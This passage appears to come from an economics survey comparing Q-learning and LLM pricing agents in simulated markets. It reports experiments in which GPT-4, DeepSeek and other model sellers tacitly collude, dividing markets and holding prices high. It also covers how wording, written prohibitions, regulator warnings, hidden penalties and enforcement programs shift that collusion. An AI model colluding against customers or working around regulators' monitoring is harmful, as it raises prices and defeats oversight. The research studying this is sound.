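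A longer memory slows a Q-learner's learning because each additional period multiplies the situations it has to experience. This effect does not carry over to LLM agents, which can apply what they learned in one situation to another. The one comparison of five and 100 periods showed no sign that a longer record helps or hinders them.

A Q-learner lowers its estimate of the profit from a price cut only after cuts have led to lower profits, but an LLM agent may predict a price war because its model's training data described price wars, even if no rival has ever started one. If two Q-learners without memory keep their prices high, they must have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. Two LLM agents without memory might keep their prices high even if they predict that undercutting would raise profits immediately, because each also predicts a punishment that the other could not carry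 out.

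## Wording the seller's instructions

The numbers in a Q-learner's update rule fix its goal, whereas an LLM agent has to interpret a written instruction. A request for long-run profit doesn't specify how long the long run is, how much risk to take, or whether a price cut helps or harms. Bichler and colleagues describe the prompt as filling the role of the formal payoff function in other algorithms. Two firms that both want the highest long-run profit might end up with different prices because they worded the request differently.

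### Two ways to ask for profit

The main experiment by Fish and colleagues uses two prompt prefixes, P1 and P2, which share a request for long-run profit but differ in the text that follows it.

| | Profit prefix (P1) | Undercutting prefix (P2) |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring | Try many pricing strategies | The same, "including possibly risky or aggressive options" |
| Profit | "you should not take actions which undermine profitability" | Nothing further |
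| Price cuts | Nothing | "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold" |
| Settling on a strategy | Nothing | Only when confident that it earns the most |

GPT-4 sellers given the undercutting prefix charged an average price of 1.689, while those given the profit prefix charged more and earned near-monopoly profits. A price difference this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.00001). The evidence for a difference in profits is weaker (p < 0.05), partly because profit changes little near the monopoly price.

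One possible explanation is that only the undercutting prefix contains information about demand. Asker and colleagues had shown that such information can greatly change what Q-learners charge. But GPT-4 already had this information with either prefix. Forty agents, 20 with each prefix, all said that undercutting sells more. An LLM agent can apparently price differently when its prompt draws attention to information it already has.

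The sentence about price cuts may not be the cause, because the prefixes differ in four ways and Fish and colleagues did not vary them one at a time. The profit prefix might discourage experiments, since a seller that regards a price cut as undermining profitability won't try one. The undercutting prefix encourages risky experiments. Among memoryless Q-learners, changing only how they explored brought prices from well above cost to nearly competitive, so exploration could plausibly explain much of the gap here too.

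The sellers' notes are consistent with both explanations. Fish and colleagues split the plans into 88,419 sentences and grouped them by meaning. Sentences about continuing to undercut the competitor were most typical of the undercutting prefix, and sentences about staying in a profitable price range were most typical of the profit prefix. Price wars also came up more often with the profit prefix, but only 239 sentences mentioned them.

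When Fish and colleagues replaced sellers' plans, the effect on the next price depended on the prefix. A plan to avoid a price war raised the price by 0.058 for sellers with the undercutting prefix and by 0.020 for sellers with the profit prefix. A plan to undercut lowered the price by 0.050 with the profit prefix and by 0.025 with the undercutting prefix. Each plan had a larger effect when the prefix favored the opposite price change, which suggests that a prefix favoring the same change had already produced part of the plan's effect. These changes are small compared with the 0.452 gap between the Nash and monopoly prices, but each is the effect on a single decision.

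The prefixes also led to different prices when the sellers ran on DeepSeek-V3.1 instead of GPT-4. In Garra's seven runs with each prefix at one currency scale, the sellers charged 1.730 with the profit prefix and 1.398, below the Nash price of 1.473, with the undercutting prefix. Two sellers that both charged 1.398 would each earn 19.0 per period, compared with 22.3 at the Nash price and 31.2 at 1.730.

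### Asking for profit sooner

If the threat of a price war keeps prices high, sellers that put less weight on future profit should charge less. Calvano and colleagues found this in Q-learners when they lowered the discount factor. At Harrington's suggestion, Fish and colleagues tried to produce the same effect with words, changing the goal in the undercutting prefix to maximising profit "over many periods while recognizing that profit received sooner is always preferred" to later profit.

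This third prefix, P3, had no visible effect on prices. In 12 runs with GPT-4, the average price was 1.685, compared with 1.689 for the original undercutting prefix. The average profit was 28.3, compared with 28.6. The median price was slightly higher with P3, at 1.680 compared with 1.663.

Unexpectedly, sellers with the new prefix were 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars in their plans as sellers with the original undercutting prefix. Fish and colleagues speculate that talking about the future, even to make it less important, led the model to think about it more, just as people who try to suppress a thought can end up thinking about it more often. They did not test this explanation.

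### Stating patience as a number

Keppo and colleagues stated the discount factor as a number in the prompt, next to the production cost, and asked the sellers to maximise discounted profit. They ran each pairing ten times with their DeepSeek model and five times with GPT-5-mini. A run ended once the two prices had stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods.

| Discount factors of the two sellers | DeepSeek price | Relative to Nash | GPT-5-mini price | Relative to Nash |
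|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.95 | 1.801 | +22% | 2.312 | +57% |
| 0.95 and 0 | 1.619 | +10% | 1.999 | +36% |
| 0 and 0 | 1.472 | 0% | 1.046 | −29% |

With both models, less patient sellers charged lower prices, as theory predicts. The DeepSeek sellers with a discount factor of zero charged almost exactly the Nash price, as sellers that care only about current profit should.

The result for one patient and one short-sighted seller is harder to explain as collusion. In the model that Keppo and colleagues use, a collusive price lasts only if both sellers are patient enough, so a single seller with a discount factor of zero should bring the price down to the Nash level. In the run they describe in detail, the patient seller charged about 1.65 and the short-sighted one about 1.60. By the logit formula, the best current-period price against a rival charging 1.65 is about 1.55, but charging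 1.60 instead lowers profit by less than 1 percent. The short-sighted seller therefore came close to following its instructions. Its price was above the Nash level because its rival's price was high, which doesn't require a threat of punishment.

The GPT-5-mini sellers with a discount factor of zero charged 1.046, barely above the unit cost of 1. A seller facing a rival at that price would earn the most that period by charging about 1.33, which would more than triple its profit. The zero in the prompt therefore did more than remove the sellers' concern for the future. The model may have been following the textbook result for identical products, where competition drives the price down to cost.

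### Why one instruction worked and the other did not

Fish and colleagues found no effect of asking for profit sooner, while Keppo and colleagues found a large effect of changing the discount factor. The results probably differ because the two instructions mean different things. A preference for earlier profit is consistent with any discount factor below 1, including 0.95. In the two-firm logit market, sellers need a discount factor of only about 0.17 to sustain a price of 1.70, so two sellers that followed the P3 instruction perfectly could still have charged 1.69. The P3 instruction also kept the goal of earning profit over many periods, whereas a discount factor of zero gives sellers no reason to give up profit today.

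The models might also differ in how they respond to such instructions. Fish and colleagues used GPT-4, whereas Keppo and colleagues used a newer model trained to reason at length. Like DeepSeek, GPT-5-mini responds to a stated discount factor, but the results don't show how either model would respond to a preference expressed in words. Models may simply respond more to a precise number than to a vague sentence.

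To separate these explanations, researchers could give GPT-4 a discount factor of zero, or tell the DeepSeek sellers in words to care only about this period's profit. Testing values between 0 and 0.95 would also help. If LLM sellers responded to the discount factor as the theory describes, the monopoly price should become unsustainable below about 0.39, while somewhat lower prices would remain sustainable. The published comparison covers only the two extremes, so it shows that LLM sellers can respond to patience, but not that they weigh future profit by the discount factor they are given.

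### Telling sellers not to collude

If wording can raise prices, a firm or regulator might hope to lower them with an explicit instruction. Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini sellers to avoid collusion without explaining how. With two patient sellers and five runs per condition, the average price fell from 2.312 to 1.044.

This fall is too large to be a return to normal competition, since two sellers that both charge 1.044 earn about a tenth of what they would at the Nash price. GPT-5-mini sellers charged almost the same price, 1.046, with a discount factor of zero and no instruction about collusion. Two different instructions had nearly the same result, perhaps because the model treats any request to compete as a request to price near cost. When one of the two patient sellers could not see its rival's prices, the instruction about collusion lowered the average price only to 1.444, just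 below the Nash price.

Customers would benefit from such low prices, but firms would have little reason to use an instruction that costs them most of their profit. Keppo and colleagues add that an authority might not be able to verify that a firm was using the instruction.

A written prohibition had much less effect in *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026). The two sellers choose quantities instead of prices, as Waltman and Kaymak's Q-learners do, but for two products. They can collude by dividing the market, with each specialising in one product. The paper scores collusion from 0 to 4 by how far specialisation and market concentration exceed their levels in the one-period equilibrium.

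Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared a prohibition in the sellers' instructions with no prohibition and with an enforcement program. They ran each condition 90 times, using three models and the three possible pairings of them. The prohibition told sellers not to coordinate output, divide the market or restrict production to raise prices. It warned that their decisions might be monitored, but it also told them to maximise their own firm's profit.

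| Condition | Average collusion score | Runs with the highest score |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 3.10 | 50% |
| Written prohibition | 3.02 | 44% |
| Enforcement program | 1.82 | 6% |

The prohibition had a small effect on average, but the effect differed between models. With two Grok-4 Fast sellers, the score fell from 3.20 to 2.40. With two GPT-5 Mini sellers, it rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Yet GPT-5 Mini cut its prices almost to cost when Keppo and colleagues told it not to collude. The two experiments differ in the market, the wording and the measure of collusion, so it is unclear which difference explains the contrasting results. The renewed request for profit may have weakened the prohibition.

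The enforcement program, which contains no language model, checks the firms' output for signs of coordination. It begins with a warning, then takes 35, 75 or 100 percent of a round's profit as a fine, and as a last resort suspends the firm. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues base it on the condition

$$pS \ge \pi_C - \pi_N$$

Here $p$ is the probability that evidence of collusion leads to a sanction, $S$ is the expected loss from the sanction, and the right-hand side is the extra profit per round from colluding. Across the 90 runs, the program issued 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

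The experiment can't show that the fines alone reduced collusion, because the program also changed the prompt. Each round, sellers read a notice about their status, which advised firms under sanction or recovering from one to diversify across products. This advice is more specific than the prohibition, and the model reads it again each round with an update on its progress. No condition tested the notices or the fines alone. The program also checked for specialisation and concentration, the same things the collusion score measures, so a seller could improve its score by spreading its output over both products without otherwise competing harder.

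### A warning and a hidden penalty

Garra separated wording from incentives more cleanly, using the same pricing market as Fish and colleagues. One treatment warned sellers in the prompt that a regulator was monitoring the market and might penalise sustained supracompetitive prices. Another reduced the profits of sellers that charged high prices, without telling them why. A third added a seller that picked its price at random from a narrow range around the Nash price. Each figure below is the average price index across seven runs with DeepSeek-V3.1.

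| Treatment | Profit prefix | Undercutting prefix |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Warning | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Hidden penalty | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| Random third seller | −0.37 | −0.57 |

The warning more than halved the price index for sellers with the profit prefix, but six of the seven runs still ended above the Nash price. With the undercutting prefix, prices rose slightly towards the Nash level, though this could be chance.

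The hidden penalty is a detection probability multiplied by a running total of the seller's past overcharges, in which older overcharges gradually count for less. The probability rises when average prices over the last 25 periods are well above the Nash level, and when prices are increasing. The program subtracts the penalty from each seller's profit. If both sellers held the monopoly price, the penalty would settle at about 16.3 per period. Each would keep 17.4 of its 33.75 profit, less than the 22.3 it would earn at the Nash price.

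The penalty is much milder at moderate prices. By the same formulas, two sellers that both charged about 1.65 would keep 26.9 each, which is close to the best they could do together. Sellers that coordinated perfectly would stay about 40 percent of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price. Garra's sellers with the profit prefix averaged 1.508, only 8 percent of the way. They lowered their prices further than they needed to, and Garra found no clear sign in their notes that they had recognised the penalty. They may simply have moved away from high prices because those prices earned less than before.

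The third seller had the largest effect, even when measured against new benchmarks that allow for the extra competition. With it in the market, the Nash price for the two LLM sellers is 1.389, and they charged 1.325 with the profit prefix and 1.290 with the undercutting prefix. But adding a seller changes the market itself, and a regulator can't easily create a new competitor.

Garra ranks the penalty above the warning, but this ranking is tentative because each treatment had only seven runs. The reported statistical tests compare the two prefixes within each treatment, not the treatments with each other. Under the warning, the difference between the prefixes was no longer statistically significant, but the price index was still 0.29 higher with the profit prefix. A larger experiment might well find that wording still matters when sellers are told a regulator is watching.

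### Where Q-learning results help

A Q-learning experiment can predict the effect of changing incentives better than the effect of changing wording. A fine lowers the profit that goes into a Q-learner's table, so researchers could test Garra's hidden penalty on Q-learners in its original form, but they could not test the warning because a Q-learner does not read text.

The Q-learning result partly predicts how patience affects language-model sellers' prices. Both kinds of seller charged less when researchers made them less patient, so the result predicted the direction of the effect when the instruction was a clear number, but not its size. Two GPT-5-mini sellers with a discount factor of zero charged far less than the Nash price, whereas impatient Q-learners stayed slightly above it. The Q-learning result also doesn't show how a model will interpret a vague instruction to prefer earlier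 profit.

The profit and undercutting prefixes state the same goal, so a researcher translating them into Q-learners would give both the same profits and discount factor. Only the exploration rate might differ, and the prefixes don't specify by how much. Yet the average price of Garra's sellers differed by 0.33 between the two prefixes, almost three quarters of the distance between the Nash and monopoly prices. A forecaster can set up a Q-learning simulation knowing only that two firms want long-run profit, but would have to test the exact prompts with the models the firms use to predict what their LLM agents will charge.

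## Giving the sellers different costs

Almost all the sellers discussed so far had the same unit cost. Real competitors' costs usually differ, since one may have a cheaper supplier or a newer warehouse. Economists have traditionally expected such differences to make tacit collusion harder.

Calvano and colleagues describe the difficulty as a coordination problem. Without communicating, firms with equal costs mainly have to settle on how high the price should be, but firms with unequal costs must also settle on the gap between their prices, which determines how they divide the profit.

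### Why the firms disagree

Suppose that one firm in the two-firm logit market has a unit cost of 1 and the other has a unit cost of 0.5. If both had to charge the same price, the high-cost firm's profit would be highest at 1.93 and the low-cost firm's at 1.81. The low-cost firm would earn even more if it could charge less than its rival without starting a price war. Charging the same price is an obvious compromise when costs are equal, but here it favours the high-cost firm.

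The firms also differ in how much they can hurt each other. If the low-cost firm priced at its own cost, the high-cost firm could earn at most 0.012 per period. If the high-cost firm priced at its own cost, the low-cost firm could still earn 0.248, so a price war threatens it less.

An efficient firm can also make collusion harder by staying out of it. Cheikbossian and Mahenc, in *On the Difficulty of Collusion*, model a group of identical firms that collude while a more efficient rival always maximises its current profit. The group can collude more easily when its cost disadvantage is smaller.

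When costs change over time, a seller may not know its rival's current cost. Athey and Bagwell (2004), in *Collusion with Persistent Cost Shocks*, analyse firms that see each other's prices but not each other's costs. Colluding firms would like whichever of them currently has the lowest cost to serve the market, but there is generally a trade-off between doing this and keeping prices high. One reason is that a firm allowed to charge less when its cost falls has an incentive to act as if its cost had fallen. A Q-learner would face the same difficulty, because its rival's past prices don't reveal whether a cut came from lower costs or from an attempt to win customers. It would also need a larger table, with 450 rows instead of 225 if its own cost had two possible levels.

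### The monopoly outcome with costs of 1 and 0.5

At the Nash prices, each firm's margin is still 0.25 divided by the share of customers it does not serve. Solving the two conditions together gives prices of 1.372 for the high-cost firm and 1.204 for the low-cost firm. The high-cost firm serves 33 percent of customers and earns 0.122, while the low-cost firm serves 64 percent and earns 0.454.

A single owner of both products would add the same margin to each cost. That margin is

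$$m = \frac{0.25}{q_0} = 1.198$$

where $q_0$ is again the share of customers who buy nothing, now 21 percent. The prices are therefore 2.198 and 1.698. The total profit rises from 0.576 to 0.948, but all of the increase goes to the low-cost firm. The high-cost firm's product now costs 0.50 more than its rival's, so its share of customers drops to 9 percent and its profit to 0.113, less than it earned under competition.

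A single owner of both firms wouldn't mind the high-cost firm getting a smaller share, because the owner collects both profits. Two separate firms could achieve the same result if the low-cost firm paid its rival to accept the smaller share, but pricing programs that can only post prices cannot make that payment.

The table compares this outcome with one where both firms earn about 62 percent more than at the Nash prices, and one where they charge the same price. The last two columns give each firm's critical discount factor, assuming that any undercutting leads to Nash prices forever.

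| Outcome | Prices (high-cost, low-cost) | High-cost profit | Low-cost profit | Profit index | High-cost critical factor | Low-cost critical factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 1.37, 1.20 | 0.122 | 0.454 | 0 | – | – |
| Highest joint profit | 2.20, 1.70 | 0.113 | 0.835 | 1 | None below 1 | 0.04 |
| Equal percentage gains | 2.02, 1.74 | 0.198 | 0.738 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Same price | 1.80, 1.80 | 0.327 | 0.531 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.69 |

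Which firm is more tempted to undercut depends on how the two divide the profit. At the prices that maximize joint profit, the high-cost firm earns less than it would at Nash prices, and it could nearly triple its profit to 0.321 by undercutting. At a common price of 1.80, the low-cost firm is more tempted.

The high-cost firm would therefore reject the monopoly outcome if a return to Nash prices were the only threat. Its rival could in theory make a worse threat, to push the high-cost firm's profit far below 0.122, but carrying it out would cost the rival most of its own profit.

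If the high-cost firm charged 2.14 instead of 2.20, it would earn 0.133, and at a discount factor of 0.95 it would no longer gain by undercutting. The profit index would still be 0.998. So patient firms can get very close to the maximum joint profit without side payments if they find the right pair of prices.

The profit index needs more care here mainly because it doesn't measure how the firms split the profit. The index is 0.76 when both firms charge 1.80, which almost triples the high-cost firm's profit but raises the low-cost firm's by only 17 percent. Many other price pairs give the same index with a very different split. An experiment with unequal costs should therefore report each firm's profit relative to its own Nash profit.

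### Q-learners with unequal costs

Calvano and colleagues kept one Q-learner's cost at 1 and lowered the other's in steps. The last column shows the ratio of the high-cost seller's profit to its Nash profit, divided by the same ratio for the low-cost seller. A value above 1 means the high-cost seller gained proportionally more.

| Cost of the other seller | Its Nash market share | Profit index | Relative gain of the high-cost seller |
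|---|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | 50% | 0.849 | 0.997 |
| 0.875 | 55% | 0.841 | 1.050 |
| 0.750 | 59% | 0.812 | 1.121 |
| 0.625 | 63% | 0.781 | 1.193 |
| 0.500 | 66% | 0.759 | 1.265 |
| 0.250 | 72% | 0.713 | 1.442 |

Profits stayed far above the competitive level even when one seller's cost was a quarter of the other's. With costs of 1 and 0.5, the averages imply that the high-cost seller earned roughly 1.8 times its Nash profit and the low-cost seller 1.4 times. The low-cost seller still took about two thirds of the extra profit because its Nash profit was much higher.

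Calvano and colleagues attribute the fall in the profit index to this division. Maximising joint profit would require the efficient seller to expand and the inefficient one to contract. The Q-learners instead settled on prices that were better for the inefficient seller, and so gave up some joint profit. On this account, unequal costs changed the outcome the sellers coordinated on without making coordination harder.

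The logit formulas allow a rough check of that explanation. With costs of 1 and 0.5, the profit index can reach only about 0.93 if the sellers divide the profit as the Q-learners did. Equal-cost sellers scored 0.849 out of a possible 1, and the same share of the lower ceiling is 0.849 × 0.93, or 0.79. The Q-learners with unequal costs scored 0.759, so the division of profit accounts for roughly two thirds of the fall from 0.849. The same calculation for a cost of 0.25 also gives about two thirds. The rest of the fall could come from slightly harder coordination or from averaging over sessions that divided the profit in different ways.

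The price lists may have helped the Q-learners find a sensible gap between their prices. Each Q-learner chooses from a list that runs from just below its own Nash price to just above its own joint-profit price. When the low-cost seller's cost is 0.5, its list ends at about 1.75 and its rival's at 2.28. The sellers therefore could not both charge 1.80, and in most of the available price pairs the low-cost seller charged less. An LLM agent gets no such list and has to work out the gap itself.

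### Unequal quality in a market with LLM sellers

Fish and colleagues gave their GPT-4 sellers the same cost of 1 but products of different quality, 2 for one and 2.75 for the other. They ran 12 markets with each of their two prompt prefixes. Under both prefixes, both sellers set supracompetitive prices and earned supracompetitive profits. The seller with the better product charged and earned more.

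This experiment is close to a test of unequal costs, because a product's appeal in the logit formula depends on its quality minus its price. Raising a firm's quality by 0.75 therefore has the same effect on its margin, sales and profit as lowering its cost by 0.75, except that its price is 0.75 higher. Economically, the GPT-4 sellers were in the same market as the Q-learners in the last row of the table, whose costs were 1 and 0.25.

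In that market, the weaker firm earns 0.094 at the Nash prices but only 0.054 when the firms maximise their joint profit. Both GPT-4 sellers earned more than their Nash profits, so the weaker one must have earned much more than it would have under joint-profit maximisation. One could have predicted this from the Q-learners' results.

However, a language model may not treat the two versions alike. The prompt gives the seller's cost but not its quality. A seller typically charges more than its rival if its product is better, and less if its cost is lower. In the quality version, the Nash prices are 1.34 and 1.86, but the joint-profit price is 2.38 for both sellers. In the cost version, the joint-profit prices are 2.38 and 1.63. If language-model sellers tend to match their rival's price, they might reach the joint-profit outcome more easily when quality differs than when cost does.

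### The one price experiment with unequal costs

Han, Wu and Xiao (2023), in *"Guinea Pig Trials" Utilizing GPT*, let two GPT-4 sellers set prices with unit costs of 2 and 5. Their products are imperfect substitutes, but demand is linear:

$$q_1 = 1400 - 200p_1 + 100p_2$$

and the same formula with the prices swapped gives the other seller's sales. Each seller sees the last 20 rounds in detail. Every 20 rounds, it also reviews averages from up to 400 past rounds and revises a written strategy. The prompt tells it that the game is not zero-sum and that the goal is to maximise its own profit, not to beat the other player.

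Solving for the benchmarks gives almost the same conflict as in the logit market:

| Outcome | Low-cost price | High-cost price | Low-cost profit | High-cost profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 6.40 | 7.60 | 3,872 | 1,352 |
| Halfway | 7.20 | 8.55 | 4,238 | 1,456 |
| Highest joint profit | 8.00 | 9.50 | 4,500 | 1,350 |

The high-cost seller earns slightly less at the joint-profit prices than at the Nash prices, but 8 percent more at prices halfway between them. Both sellers therefore have a reason to raise their prices above the Nash level, but only the low-cost seller has a reason to go as high as the joint-profit level.

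Sellers encouraged in the prompt to actively explore different prices both ended up charging between their Nash and joint-profit prices. Those told to price aggressively alternated between high prices and price wars. Han and colleagues saw the same two patterns when both sellers had a cost of 2, so the instructions seem to have affected the pattern more than the costs did.

Han and colleagues interpret the first result as agreeing with what Calvano and colleagues found for Q-learners. The direction agrees, but the evidence comes from only one run of 1,000 rounds with the exploring instruction and two runs with the aggressive one. Han and colleagues show prices only in graphs and don't report average profits, so it is unclear whether the high-cost seller gained proportionally more, as it did among Q-learners. One run is also too few to estimate how much unequal costs lower the profit index.

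### Dividing two markets

Unequal costs can also make collusion easier. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) had two firms choose how much to produce of two products, A and B. One firm could make A for 40 and B for 50, and the other had the opposite costs. The price of each product was 100 minus half the total quantity. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues later used this market to test enforcement.

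In the one-period equilibrium, each firm makes 46.7 units of its lower-cost product and 26.7 of its higher-cost one. Both products sell for 63.3, and each firm earns 1,444 per round. If each firm instead makes only its lower-cost product and acts as a monopolist, it produces 60 units, sells them at 70 and earns 1,800 per round.

Because the firms' costs mirror each other, the arrangement that maximises joint profit also gives both firms the same profit, which removes the conflict found in the logit market. Neither firm needs a side payment, because each gives up one product and gains the other. The cost difference also suggests which firm should take which product.

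Lin and colleagues ran this market for 50 rounds with six models, each paired with itself. The agents saw the last 15 rounds and kept plans and insights. In a representative run with GPT-4.1, each firm became the only producer of one product. Consumer surplus, a measure of how much customers benefit from buying, was 73 percent of its equilibrium level, compared with 67 percent under full monopoly. Many models divided the market, but only a few restricted output enough to harm customers.

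The gap between those two results matters because specialisation isn't necessarily collusive. If only the cheaper producer makes each product, the same output costs less to make. Customers are worse off only if the firms also cut total output below the equilibrium level.

Lin and colleagues argue that the agents did collude, because they never re-entered a market they had left even though it would have been profitable. By the formulas above, a firm that started making 20 units of its expensive product would raise its profit from 1,800 to 2,000 for one round. The agents' notes partly support this reading. One GPT-4.1 agent planned to watch for retaliation by its competitor.

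But a simpler explanation is that the agents are following their prompt, which includes the advice that producing little or none of a product may be justified, especially when its cost is high. An agent that follows this advice will leave the market for its high-cost product without expecting anything in return. It may then stay out because it has stopped checking whether re-entry would be profitable. Lin and colleagues did not force an agent to re-enter to see how the other would respond.

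The advice about high costs can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 agents also divided the market when the costs were 49 and 50. A difference that small hardly changes the profit from either product, though it may have helped the agents settle on which product each would make. Lin and colleagues also report more concentration than in equilibrium when both products cost 50. These results don't show how two sellers of a single product would price if one had lower costs, because the high-cost seller would have no second market to take in exchange.

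### An experiment that would fill the gap

A larger experiment could run Fish and colleagues' agents in the logit market and give them the same costs as the Q-learners. That would allow a direct comparison of the two kinds of seller at every level of cost inequality.

| Treatment | Costs | Qualities | What it would test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 and 1 | 2 and 2 | How the chosen model prices with equal costs |
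| Moderate difference | 1 and 0.75 | 2 and 2 | Whether a small difference matters |
| Large difference | 1 and 0.5 | 2 and 2 | What happens when the high-cost seller loses from joint-profit pricing |
| Very large difference | 1 and 0.25 | 2 and 2 | Whether prices stay high when that loss is much larger |
| Quality difference | 1 and 1 | 2 and 2.75 | Whether the same economic problem leads to the same profits in a different form |
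| Known costs | 1 and 0.5 | 2 and 2 | Whether telling sellers their rival's cost helps them coordinate |

Both sellers should run on the same model, because Lee found that models differ in whether they lead prices up or follow. That model should first pass the single-seller test at every cost. Both sellers should also have the same price ceiling, because separate ceilings based on their different monopoly prices would give each a hint about its own best price. Each treatment would need at least 21 runs, the number Fish and colleagues used in their main experiment.

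The main measures would be each seller's price index, calculated from its own benchmarks, and its profit as a multiple of its own Nash profit. With costs of 1 and 0.5, these multiples would distinguish between outcomes that can have similar profit indices. If LLM sellers behave like Q-learners, the high-cost seller should earn about 1.8 times its Nash profit and the low-cost seller about 1.4 times. If they both charge 1.80, the profit index will be almost the same, but the multiples will be 2.7 and 1.2. If they maximise joint profit, the multiples will be 0.9 and 1.8.

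## Mixing different kinds and numbers of sellers

Nearly all the markets described so far had two sellers running the same program. Real markets often have more sellers, and they may buy their pricing software from different suppliers. Economists have traditionally expected tacit collusion to be harder in such markets, because each seller has to predict more rivals, or rivals unlike itself.

### Three, four and five sellers

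Adding sellers changes the benchmark prices even when costs, quality and customers stay the same. A seller with more rivals loses more customers when it raises its price, so the Nash price falls. The monopoly price rises, because an owner with more products to offer loses fewer customers to the option of buying nothing. The logit formulas with the standard parameters give these values:

| Sellers | Nash price | Monopoly price | One-period gain from the best cut below the monopoly price | Critical discount factor |
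|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.473 | 1.925 | 22% | 0.39 |
| 3 | 1.370 | 2.000 | 50% | 0.49 |
| 4 | 1.331 | 2.054 | 77% | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.312 | 2.097 | 102% | 0.62 |

Undercutting becomes much more tempting as the number of sellers grows, but five sellers can still sustain the monopoly price with a discount factor far below 0.95. If five sellers this patient end up with lower prices, they have probably failed to coordinate.

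When Calvano and colleagues added a third seller, the Q-learners' profit index fell from 0.85 to 0.64, and with a fourth it fell to 0.56. Part of each drop came from the larger table, which had over 750,000 entries with four sellers. Price cuts still led to punishment, which was generally longer and harsher than with two sellers. People seem to find it harder than Q-learners do to collude in larger groups. In early laboratory experiments, tacit collusion was rare among three human sellers and almost never occurred among four, though some later experiments found levels close to the Q-learners'.

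Keppo and colleagues ran the same market with three, four and five copies of their 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, ten times each. They report average prices 36, 11 and 3 percent above the competitive level and conclude that adding sellers breaks up collusion. However, they calculate all three percentages relative to 1.47, the Nash price for two sellers. The table instead compares each average with the Nash price for the actual number of sellers.

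| Sellers | Average price | Published rise above Nash | Rise above the correct Nash price | Price index | Profit index if all charged this price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 22% | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 23% | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 15% | 0.26 | 0.36 |

Prices still fall when the number of sellers rises from three to five, but five sellers' prices are no longer close to the competitive level. Their true average price is also higher than 1.51, because the five-seller runs never met the convergence test, and for such runs Keppo and colleagues report the lowest price that any seller charged in the last period.

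The five sellers did not converge on a price. Markets with two sellers met the convergence test, which requires prices to stay close together, after 195 periods on average, those with three after 208 and those with four after 542. The test is stricter with more sellers, because one seller whose price keeps moving is enough to fail it. The experiment therefore shows that convergence takes longer in larger markets and that prices are lower with four or five sellers than with three, but it doesn't show that the extra sellers restore competition.

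With three sellers, all of them charged exactly the monopoly price of 2.00. The match could be a coincidence, because 2.00 is also a round number and one seller justified it as being in line with its competitors' prices. Running the market at a currency scale where the monopoly price is not round would test this.

Q-learners' results would have predicted LLM agents' pricing fairly well with four sellers, where the two profit indices are 0.56 and about 0.57, but poorly with three, where the Q-learners' profits fell and the LLM agents' rose.

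Other experiments also find high prices with more than two sellers. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested nine models in markets of two and three sellers. The three proprietary models kept prices above the Nash level in both. In the market with identical products, Bichler and colleagues ran groups of three and four of their raw-record sellers, which read every past price and set a new one each period. The three sellers repeatedly undercut each other and then returned to high prices, and the market price averaged 0.26 over the last 100 periods. The four sellers all settled on 0.36, the highest price customers would pay. This shows that four sellers can collude perfectly, but each group was run only once, so the results don't show that four collude better than three.

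### Language models against Q-learners

Keppo and colleagues also paired their DeepSeek seller with a Q-learner. They first trained Q-learners against each other until their strategies stopped changing, then put one in a market with the LLM seller for up to 1,000 periods. They froze the Q-learner's table in one condition and let it keep updating in the other.

None of the 20 runs converged. The lower of the two final prices averaged 1.51 when the Q-learner was frozen and 1.58 when it kept learning, compared with 1.80 for two LLM sellers. Keppo and colleagues suggest that the LLM seller tried to signal cooperation through stable prices and that the Q-learner could not interpret the signal. In one run the LLM seller held its price at 1.59 to encourage stability, then lowered its price to match its rival's 1.51.

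The same thing might have happened with any unfamiliar rival, since trained Q-learners also lose most of their extra profit when they first meet a new Q-learner. If both sellers had charged the final prices that Keppo and colleagues report, their profit indices would have been 0.12 and 0.38. Re-matched Q-learners at first had an index of about 0.20, which is between these two values.

The Q-learners may also have been poor at colluding to begin with. Under Keppo and colleagues' settings, random exploration fades a thousand times as fast as in the experiment that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely. At that rate, a Q-learner would make only about 250 random choices in total, for a table that has 3,375 entries in the standard design. A better test would use thoroughly trained Q-learners and compare an unfamiliar LLM seller with an unfamiliar Q-learner.

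### Language models against other pricing rules

Bichler and colleagues found that an LLM seller can reach the monopoly price with a rival far simpler than a Q-learner. In the market with identical products, the rival followed a fixed rule of raising its price one step after a period with sales and lowering it one step after a period without. From the third period on, the LLM seller matched the rival's price exactly. The two split the customers, so the rival kept raising its price and the LLM seller kept following. By period 21 both charged 0.36, and they stayed there. This is only one run, but it shows that two sellers can keep prices high even if one of them has no concept of cooperation.

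The LLM sellers mostly profited by undercutting when they faced algorithms that learn. Bichler and colleagues paired their summary-based seller, which sees only average results for each of its own prices, with each of four standard learning algorithms, including Exp3, UCB and PPO. Over 2,000 periods and ten runs per pairing, it earned 71 to 72 percent of the pair's combined profit. The learning algorithms needed far longer than 2,000 periods to learn competitive prices, and the summary-based seller charged less than they did in most of the late periods.

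Customers do better with such a mixture than with two raw-record sellers, but worse than with two summary-based sellers. They kept 72 to 84 percent of the total gains from trade when the summary-based seller faced a standard learner. They would have kept 15 percent with two raw-record sellers and 95 percent with two summary-based sellers.

LLM sellers can also lose out. A raw-record LLM seller faced an algorithm that used its rival's price to calculate what each price would have earned. The algorithm priced one or two steps below the LLM seller's high price. After about 200 periods the LLM seller stopped charging that high price, and both prices fell to about 0.19. Over all 300 periods, the algorithm took 71 percent of the combined profit.

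### One high price and one slightly lower

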